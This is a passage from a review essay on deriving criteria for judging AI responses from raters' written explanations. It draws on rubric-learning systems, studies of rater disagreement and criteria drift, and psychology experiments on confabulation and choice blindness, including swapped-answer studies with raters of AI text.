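Sotopia's designers proposed seven dimensions of social skill. AutoLibra recovered one of them, goal completion, and split another, believability, into more concrete metrics. It also found qualities outside the seven, such as negotiation tactics and knowing when to end a conversation. It found no counterpart for the other five, which include keeping secrets and following social rules. Zhu and colleagues still consider those five valuable and note that some concern rare behaviour. Feedback can therefore add criteria to a designed list but is a poor replacement for it.

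Coverage measures whether the metrics account for what people wrote, which may differ from what drives their choices. Redundancy is harder to interpret because a mark that matches no comment may be trivial, a duplicate, or about something people care about but did not mention. AutoLibra therefore risks discarding unstated criteria when it chooses the set of metrics with the lowest redundancy.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a web agent on the sessions that scored highest on the metrics, and its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds. When they instead selected sessions by whether a judge thought the task was complete, the success rate did not improve significantly.

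Some systems don't use raters' explanations. *AutoMetrics* (2025) builds evaluators from ratings, thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, and behaviour. *CriticGen* (2026) uses a model to derive criteria from a question and an answer.

### Learning a rubric from comments in the margin

When reviewers attach each comment to a passage, no one has to work out which text the comment is about. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) used such comments to learn a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and includes examples.

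A model drafts a rubric from a set of comments. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and records which criteria it relied on. An LLM judge compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any mismatch. The model uses this explanation to revise the criteria. It may add a missing concern, split a criterion that is too broad, or merge two that overlap. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version of the rubric that predicts best on a separate set of documents and test it on a third set.

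Predicted comments scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version. Showing the model three similar past comments instead of a rubric gave 3.97. These averages overstate how well the method works on real reviewers' comments, because in seven of the nine tasks a model had written the "reviewer's" comments from an existing rubric, and recovering a written rubric is easier than putting a person's habits into words. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was in one of those seven tasks, on cybersecurity. In the two tasks with comments by real reviewers, scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.

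For research proposals, refinement expanded the rubric from five items to nine. The new items included content in the wrong section, unclear wording, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. All the comments in that task came from one reviewer, so the new items may reflect only that person's concerns. The model was also given the passages that had received comments and only had to predict the content of each comment. The test therefore does not show whether the rubric captures why a reviewer comments on one passage and not another.

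### What raters disagree about

Pairs that divide raters are a good place to look for new criteria. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied such pairs in HelpSteer2, including those filtered out of the public version, and in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better response in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

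The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. To test the categories, three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and agreed moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
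| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. HelpSteer's five attributes include verbosity and complexity but not aesthetic taste, which would be a reasonable candidate criterion for creative writing.

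Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the prompts and responses, without using the raters' own reasons. Their categories are hypotheses, as are raters' explanations, but the two come from different sources, so comparing them could be informative. If researchers repeatedly identify aesthetic taste as a cause from the pairs but raters never mention it, raters may find it hard to put into words.

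Disagreement also complicates the final test. Suppose half the raters like a warm response and the other half dislike it just as much, with weights of 1 and −1. When response A is two points warmer, the first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 12%, for an average of 50%. A choice model with one weight for everybody would give warmth a weight of zero, as if it did not matter. The researcher has to estimate separate weights for each rater, or at least for groups of raters.

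Raters sometimes value the same quality differently. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) asked six people to write criteria for a chatbot that takes down hospital patients' details. One wanted it to skip chit-chat such as saying sorry that the patient felt unwell, while two others counted the same remarks as empathy. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found through a regression that annotators gave different weights to the same qualities of a story, and the annotators' written comments supported that interpretation. A rater's explanation can reveal how they value a quality, which a single choice seldom does.

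### Criteria that appear during grading

The five steps assume that raters have stable criteria and only need to be asked for them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found otherwise in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the developer to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic tests that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners used it on a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

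Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how often such entities appeared, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to rethink what the rule against hashtags meant. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

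People can also recognise a bad output before they have a criterion for it. Participants in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues found it much easier to pick out poor replies than to explain what was wrong with them. One participant objected to a reply that contained "it sucks", but had trouble turning the objection into a rule.

It is unclear whether graders discover such criteria or create them. The participant may have disliked that kind of language all along and needed an example to notice it, or may have formed the standard while grading. Shankar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, at least for some criteria, because participants adapted them to what the model produced. They doubt that graders would settle on fixed criteria if given more time, and compare them with judges in court, who keep refining a standard as new cases come in.

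Choices made before anyone named the criterion provide some evidence of whether the rater was already using it. If candour predicts a rater's early choices as well as the later ones, the rater was probably using it from the start. If it predicts only the later ones, grading or naming it probably led the rater to start using it. By this test, the relaxed rule about proper nouns seems to have been created this way, since the early marks followed the stricter rule. The test requires the original marks, so a tool that lets people change their grades should keep the old ones.

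A researcher can't tell from early choices whether a rater already disliked a fault that no early output contained. The researcher can instead show outputs with that fault to people who have never graded. If they mark those outputs down too, the preference existed before the grading, even if nobody had thought about it.

A criterion created by grading can still be a good one. Teachers often improve their marking schemes after reading students' answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the criteria that a model proposes change during training as new errors appear, so a growing list need not reflect a hidden human preference. But a criterion created by hours of grading may matter only to graders. Someone who wants to predict what ordinary users like can check for this by testing the criterion on choices made by people who have not graded.

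### A worked test of "tone" and "depth"

In this example with invented numbers, a fixed list of criteria predicts 136 of 200 choices (68%). An analyst sorts the claims in the 200 rationales and finds two groups that the list does not cover, "tone" and "depth".

| | Rationale mentions tone | Rationale does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List predicted the choice | 20 | 116 | 136 |
| List missed the choice | 40 | 24 | 64 |

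Raters mention tone in 62.5% of the misses and 14.7% of the hits. One possible explanation is that tone sometimes outweighs every criterion on the list. Another is that many misses are probably close pairs, and raters who see little difference in substance may write about tone because they are asked for a reason. The table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Two people score every response for tone from 0 to 4, using a written definition. They see neither the choices nor the rationales. If they knew that B had won for its "warm tone", they would probably find B warmer, and the tone score would already reflect the choice it is supposed to predict. The same two people score the responses in 500 new pairs in the same way. The analyst estimates the weights from the original 200 pairs and uses them to predict the choices in the new ones. With the list alone, the analyst predicts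 340 choices correctly (68%), and with tone added, 370 (74%).

To check whether the gain is luck, the analyst looks only at pairs where the two predictions differ. Suppose adding tone corrects 55 predictions and spoils 25. If tone were useless, each change would be as likely to spoil a prediction as to correct it, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tests. With only 100 new pairs, the same rise from 68% to 74% might consist of 11 corrections and 5 spoiled predictions, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in five.

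Accuracy also rose by only 6 percentage points, although raters mentioned tone in 40 of the misses, a fifth of all pairs. If tone had explained all 40, the gain could have been as much as 20 points. Some raters may have mentioned tone when it did not decide their choice, and the scorers may have understood the word differently from the raters.

"Depth" appears in 70 rationales, compared with 60 for tone. The analyst has depth scored the same way and also counts the words in each response.

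| Qualities in the model | Correct among 500 new pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 340 | 68% |
| Fixed list, tone | 370 | 74% |
| Fixed list, depth | 355 | 71% |
| Fixed list, length | 360 | 72% |
| Fixed list, length, depth | 360 | 72% |
| Fixed list, length, tone | 385 | 77% |

Depth seems useful on its own but adds nothing once length is in the model, whereas tone still adds five points. Raters may have written "depth" when they were responding to length, or deep responses in this dataset may nearly always be long. In the second case, the analyst needs pairs of equal length that differ in depth. Length can account for a lot in real data too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the output that the researchers had made better in 66.9% of comparisons. By one estimate, about two thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length, though, as with the Arena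 votes, length need not be the cause.

Tone has now passed the test of prediction, though not yet the stronger test with edited responses.

Real gains from explanations can be smaller still. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to watch a replay of their own work and explain their choices aloud. An LLM then predicted each person's other choices (A, B or neutral) from a few examples. Adding the spoken reasons to the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Overall, the predictions did not reliably beat guessing each person's most frequent answer. He, Qi and colleagues warn that the reasons may be partly rationalisation.

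### Where the method goes wrong

Vague wording causes trouble at every step. Two EvalGen users with a rule against hashtags received the same automatic test, which looked for the "#" character. The test suited one user, but the other did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, so it was wrong for that user no matter how many outputs they graded. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest breaking a broad criterion such as friendliness into statements that are easier to check, for example that the reply uses a greeting. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short examples to criteria improved agreement between human and LLM judgements by 2% to 4%. Having an LLM expand the wording reduced agreement by 15% to 20%, probably because the meaning shifted.

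Raters also use several names for one quality. If the analyst in the worked example had made separate groups for "warm", "polite" and "not preachy", the 40 mentions of tone among the misses might have become 15, 14 and 11, and none of the groups would have stood out. The three groups' scores would also rise and fall together, so the choice model would divide the weight among them and each might look unimportant. A safer test is to add related candidates to the model together and see whether accuracy improves. Automatic grouping doesn't always remove duplicates. For example, AutoLibra's metrics for a puzzle game include both "Rule Modification" and "Rule Manipulation and Execution".

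Sorting explanations cannot recover a criterion that nobody mentions. In the worked example, 24 of the misses have no mention of tone, and some may be due to a quality that raters did not notice or did not think worth writing down. What raters mention also depends on what they see. Experts had attributed 25% of an earlier web agent's failures to misreading the screen, but AutoLibra found no metric for this. Its agents and annotators both worked from text, so that kind of failure was unlikely to come up. To find unmentioned criteria, a researcher has to search the responses rather than the explanations.

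Finally, the model that sorts the explanations can impose its own categories. Zhu and colleagues warn that their metrics could reflect the biases of the LLMs that extracted them. This risk seems especially high for specialised comments. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested whether a model could take over one human annotator's share of the labelling and found that it could not. A simple check is to ask the model for criteria without showing it any explanations. If it produces much the same list as it did with them, the explanations contributed little.

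Agreement among several models is not enough of a safeguard. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five LLM judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed with one another more on a set of summaries (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. For this reason, *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) relies on human review, with two researchers reading a random sample of 1,000 model outputs at each stage of the analysis.

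The same caution applies if a model does the blind scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma test and 32.2% in the LLaMA test. When asked to score tone, a judge like that may be scoring general quality instead, which would improve predictions whether or not tone matters. An analyst can test for this by having the model score the responses for coldness as well as warmth. If the same responses get high marks for both, the scores are not measuring tone.

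## Psychology experiments on the reasons people give for choices

Anyone who uses rationales as evidence of what drove a choice needs to know when people are likely to be wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists study this by varying one possible cause of a choice and then asking people why they chose as they did.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. In what they presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it. A survey of 378 people with four different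 nightgowns also found a preference for the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying to test whether the smell of the garments mattered.

They ran several other small experiments, in which they varied one thing and then asked people what had influenced them.

| What they varied | Its actual effect | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs that 81 students memorised, such as "ocean–moon" | Doubled the rate of related answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs. They said, for example, that Tide is the best-known brand |
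| Whether a teacher in a film was warm or cold | Changed ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent | Those who saw the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less |
| Whether a sad story described a baby's messy crib | None detected | 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the story's impact |
| Whether a power saw was running outside during a film | None detected | 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings |

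People therefore missed real influences and reported things that did not influence them. In the case of the teacher, they mistook the effect for the cause.

Nisbett and Wilson picked atypical situations, where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, though their own guesses about what would have an effect were no better than the participants' reports. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about the reasons for their ordinary judgements, but they don't measure how often this happens.

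### Shared beliefs about causes

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly lead to such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. Someone who says "I liked the people at the party" may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. People mention sheerness as a reason for liking stockings and deny that position on the table mattered, because only sheerness is a plausible reason.

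On this theory, a report is accurate whenever the belief behind it happens to be right. For example, most people believe that good academic results are a sign of intelligence. If good results do raise people's estimates of a candidate's intelligence, then someone who says they rated a candidate as intelligent "because of her results" is correct, even if they only inferred this from the general belief, as a stranger could have done.

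Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application for a counselling post. They varied five facts about the applicant: whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during the interview, had been in a car accident, and would later meet the participant. Participants read the whole file, judged the applicant on four qualities, and said how each fact had affected each judgement. A second group, the observers, never saw the file and only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive. The table gives correlations.

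| Judgement | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where cultural norms about what should matter are clear, and observers did just as well (0.98). For the other three judgements, participants' reports bore little or no relation to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

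Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have special knowledge of themselves. A person knows what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they usually react to, for example, strangers who slap them on the back. This knowledge can make their explanation better than an observer's. But according to Nisbett and Wilson, people cannot observe the process that turned all this into a judgement.

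### Confabulation and two other readings

Clinicians first used the word confabulation for a symptom of memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with brain damage who says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He gives both answers sincerely. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of grounds, so a confabulated reason can be true by luck.

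Some of the answers about the stockings may not have been confabulation. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who choose the right-hand pair and say it was the brightest. Roberto chose it because of its position and invented the brightness afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. The position made the pair look brighter to Sylvia, and she chose it for that reason, so she reports her reason correctly even though the pair was not actually brighter. Swati took "why did you choose it?" as a request to defend her choice, so she named a quality that generally makes stockings good. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the experiment.

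Swati's case may be more common among people who rate AI responses, because projects such as HelpSteer2-Preference ask for a justification. A rater may then give the best argument for the preferred response without trying to describe how they chose it.

### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Some critics question the evidence that any particular person was wrong. In an invented example, 40 of 100 shoppers choose the right-hand pair, when only 25 would have done so if position had no effect. Position changed the choice of about 15 of them, and the other 25 are right to say it made no difference to them, but the experiment can't show who belongs to which group. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

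Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a form that no result could refute. The last objection has some merit, since an inaccurate report supports the theory and an accurate one can be explained as a belief that happened to be correct. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

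The correlations in that experiment are also imprecise, because each is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one pair for each fact about the applicant. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The agreement between participants and observers is more convincing because it was high for all four judgements.

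Even that agreement has more than one explanation. Observers might guess well because they imagine themselves in the situation and think as the participants do. In that case, participants could know their own reasons perfectly and still do no better than observers. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that this comparison confounds any test of the theory. They also thought that participants could be giving the answers they believed the experimenters wanted to hear.

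Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether shoppers should have reported position as a reason. Suppose a shopper inspects the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. Because the stockings are identical, this rule leads to the right-hand pair. The shopper compared quality throughout, so it is true that they chose on quality and that position as such didn't matter to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper may know how they compared the stockings without knowing why that method favours the right-hand pair.

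Newell and Shanks also set out four requirements for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, ask about information that was relevant to the decision, come as soon as possible after the decision, and be sensitive enough to pick up what the person knows. An open question such as "why?" may not be sensitive enough. In the experiment with word pairs, almost nobody mentioned the pairs unprompted, but when asked directly, about a third accepted that the pairs had probably had an effect. Direct questions can also lead people to claim an influence that wasn't there. For some words, the number of people who said they had been influenced was more than twice the number Nisbett and Wilson estimated could have been.

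Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a verbal report depends on the kind of information it requires. People can usually say what they are attending to at the moment, so thinking aloud during a task gives useful data and changes their thinking very little. Reports made afterwards depend on memory, and people forget steps or invent them. Answers to questions about why can be even less reliable, because the questions may be about something the person never attended to and so has to infer. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of that kind. Like Nisbett and Wilson, Ericsson and Simon would therefore expect poor answers about the stockings, but they saw no reason to distrust verbal reports in general.

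### The swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card hidden behind each photograph to hand over the rejected face instead.

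Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look. They noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including all later signs of detection, including those from interviews after the experiment, raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but those who saw less similar faces did not. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice "choice blindness".

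They then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices. Three judges who did not know which were which scored each reason for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. The reasons also did not differ in length or in the amount of laughter. People questioned their own motives more often in the swapped trials, but only 5% of the reasons contained such remarks.

Some of the reasons people gave for swapped choices must have been false. A person who had picked a blonde woman and then said they chose her for her dark hair was describing the photograph they had been handed instead. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the swapped photograph was solemn. Many remarks, like those about a nice nose, were general enough to fit either face.

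In a more thorough follow-up, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues collected reasons from another 80 people and encouraged them to talk for up to a minute in half of the explanations. They measured hesitation, hedging, pronouns, verb tenses and much else in 228 reasons for real choices and 163 for undetected swaps. Two of the 47 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. In the long explanations, people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives for faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the reasons from 2005, but those were short, and the new short reasons showed no difference either. Long explanations might therefore still contain a faint trace of the real preference.

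Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate about their real choices. The similarity alone doesn't show this, because a true reason and an invented one can use the same words. But it does mean that researchers can't identify the true reasons by how detailed or confident they sound. Experimenters have since tried such swaps with people who rate AI text.

### Whether people noticed and said nothing

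A participant who says nothing about a swap may have missed it, or noticed and kept quiet. The proportion who speak up varies widely between studies, partly because experimenters have counted different things as noticing.

| Experiment | Swapped choices | What counted as noticing | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Sweden, 2005 | 354 | Saying so at the time | 13% |
| Faces, Singapore, 2014 | 160 | Saying so in a typed explanation, or once aloud | 17% |
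| Political opinions, Argentina, interviews in the street | 131 | Signs that something was wrong with the answer | 40% |
| Political opinions, Argentina, online | 4,848 | Wanting to change the altered answer | 45% |
| Landscape and other photographs, Germany, 2025 | 328 | Saying so at the time | 56% |

The Singapore experiment (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*) is the closest to ordinary rating work because its 32 participants typed their reasons. Twelve reported a swap while typing, and another 12 mentioned one only when asked in a questionnaire about problems with the task.

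Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated such silence in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the researchers swapped eight of their choices. Each picture stayed on screen for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 84% of them, including about five in six of those they had not mentioned at the time. They wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair each on average.

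Ten participants never reported a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Some of the others assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for real choices, even when they did not report the swap.

Someone who recognises a swap later may not have noticed it at the time. They could look at the pair again, remember which picture they had explained, and realise they would never have chosen it. The pupil measurements make this less likely as a general explanation. But for the swaps people never identified, the increase in pupil size was smaller and not statistically significant, with usable data from only 16 trials. According to the abstract, pupils widened whether or not people reported the swap. This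 is true of the unreported swaps as a whole, but unproven for the ones people may really have missed.

However, Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. In another study, with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikström found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice in a later memory test. Both groups could be right about their own experiments. People shown the wrong photograph through a card trick have no ordinary explanation for it, whereas people using a computer can assume it made a mistake. Grassi and colleagues' participants also saw eight swaps instead of three, and only 10 of the 41 spoke up on the first one.

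Someone who knows that the picture is wrong and explains it anyway is playing along rather than confabulating. Either way, a person who reads only the written reason sees a fluent explanation for a choice that the writer did not make.

### Weak preferences and confident answers

People should notice a swap more easily when they care about the choice. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested this shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. On a website, people marked how much they agreed with 12 political statements. The site then showed four of the answers again, two of them moved to the opposite side of the scale, and asked how confident people were in each and whether they wanted to change it. The site did not ask for reasons, but interviewers did in a smaller street experiment with 56 people, none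 of whom suspected a trick.

The 2,472 people who completed the version with altered answers left 55% of the alterations uncorrected. People with mild opinions corrected about a quarter of the alterations to their answers, and those with the strongest opinions corrected far more. Part of that difference may come from the design, which changed strong answers more, and larger changes are easier to notice however strongly someone feels. Every altered answer landed just past the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so an answer of 95 moved by 55 points and an answer of 55 moved by only 15.

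People were also slightly less confident in altered answers that they accepted (74 out of 100) than in unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale (80). Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously register the change. A simpler possibility is that some people had doubts too weak to act on.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, used electrodes on the scalp to estimate how firmly people had made a choice. Thirty participants saw an overlapping face and spiral and chose which to focus on. A computer decoded their choice from their brain signals and then displayed an image of what they had supposedly chosen, deliberately showing the wrong one a quarter of the time. Participants, who knew the image might be wrong, then reported their real choice and their confidence in it.

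| | Reports matching the decoded choice, high confidence | Reports matching the decoded choice, low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct image | 80% | 58% |
| After a wrong image | 46% | 66% |

Confident people are normally right more often, but after a wrong image they were wrong more often. Confident errors were most common when the brain signals for the original choice had been weak and variable, which suggests that people rely on outside cues when they have little internal evidence.

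This result is less certain because the decoder identified the right object only about 78% of the time in training. Whenever it was wrong, a supposedly false image was the true one, and a participant who confidently agreed with it would count as a confident confabulator. Rebouillat and colleagues found no link between weak signals and decoding errors, but they had only 20 practice trials per person for that check. Their participants also reported what they had chosen rather than why, so the experiment is more about mistaken choices than invented reasons.

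The two studies make different comparisons, so their findings about confidence don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to. Rieznik and colleagues compared people who accepted a false answer with people who accepted a true one. Rebouillat and colleagues compared people who accepted a false cue with people who resisted it, and resisting may itself make people less sure. In either case, high confidence doesn't guarantee that a report is right.

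### How explaining a preference can change it

Giving a reason can alter a preference as well as misdescribe it. Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate every face after they had finished choosing, and measured how much higher they rated the faces they had originally chosen than the ones they had rejected. These differences are in standard deviations of each participant's ratings.

| After the choice, participants | Gap the same day | Gap about two weeks later |
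|---|---|---|
| Did nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference, and explaining a false one weakened it. Two weeks later the three gaps were nearly the same. Participants looked at the face again while they typed, so some of the effect may come from the extra look rather than from writing a reason.

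In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked people for their reasons before they made a choice, rather than afterwards as in these trials. They had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse why they felt as they did before giving their ratings. Those students agreed less with experts' ratings than those who only rated the jams. In a second experiment, 243 students considered college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups' preferences moved away from expert opinion.

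Wilson and Schooler proposed a different explanation for each task. Analysing reasons can lead people to notice poor criteria, such as features that are easy to put into words, and base their choice on those. Rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike, because each has some strengths.

The students' disagreement with experts shows that analysing their reasons changed their preferences among jams. It is less clear that their preferences got worse, since a student may simply like a different jam from the experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that a preference formed after reflection could be better informed. They used a more suitable measure, which was how satisfied students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons chose different posters from those who had not, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks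 later.

The harm from giving reasons probably depends on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating facts. A rater who has to write a reason may therefore check a calculation more carefully but judge tone or style by whatever is easiest to describe.

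In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters wrote their reasons after choosing, so the writing could not have changed that choice. But they knew they would have to give a reason, and may have chosen the response that was easier to defend. They also scored five attributes of each response before choosing, much like the students who rated every attribute of every course. The simplest way to measure such effects is to ask a random half of the raters for reasons and compare the two halves' choices on the same pairs.

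### Conditions for a trustworthy reason

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify the real cause of a judgement correctly when it is easy to notice, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim can say accurately why they dislike the stranger. A false date in an answer about history may be a similar case if the rater notices it before choosing.

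They also listed influences that people are likely to miss, including the order in which options appear, contrast with whatever came just before, and the surroundings. People also find it hard to report the effect of something that did not happen, or of a manner they have few words for. A rater might dislike an answer because it never warned them of a risk, but complain about its length instead. Delay makes this worse because people forget what they saw and rely more on general beliefs.

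Training can make people's reports of their reasons more accurate. Researchers compared the weights that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave to different facts with the weights their judgments revealed. They found serious discrepancies but nearly always some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought the agreement arose because both professions learn explicit rules. A clinician can say that a high score on a schizophrenia scale suggests severe illness without examining their own thoughts. Later researchers have made the same comparison for people who rate AI responses.

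This makes raters' reasons less useful for finding unstated criteria. The reasons should be most accurate about the qualities that guidelines tell raters to consider, which the designers already know, and least accurate about influences that nobody thinks of as reasons. Rationales are most useful for revealing criteria between these extremes, which people widely recognise but the designers left out, such as candour in the tenant example.

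Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers can help a researcher judge what a set of rationales adds. The researcher could describe the two answers about the deposit to observers who have not read them, and ask what would make someone prefer the second. If the observers name candour as often as the raters do, the rationales may contain only a common belief about good answers. If the raters mention candour in particular pairs where observers would not have guessed it, they have noticed something in the text, but the researcher still has to check the raters' choices to see whether candour affected them.

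## Swapped answers and changed labels in the rating of AI text

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted Johansson and colleagues' experiment with swapped photographs to comparisons of AI responses. Fifty people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page displayed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

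Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91.0% went undetected, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. That interval treats the 200 trials as independent, but each rater completed four of them, and all 18 objections came from just 11 people. Accounting for this would widen the interval by roughly a quarter to a half, but the rate would still be very high.

One question in the study was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A rater picked the response that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page displayed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. That response does not answer the question, and it wrongly places the sun in the night sky. The rater still praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

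### What the justifications described

Most justifications were not like that one. Wu sorted all 200 by the response they seemed to describe.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the displayed response | 42 | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that the original choice lacks |
| Describes the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that the displayed response lacks |
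| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

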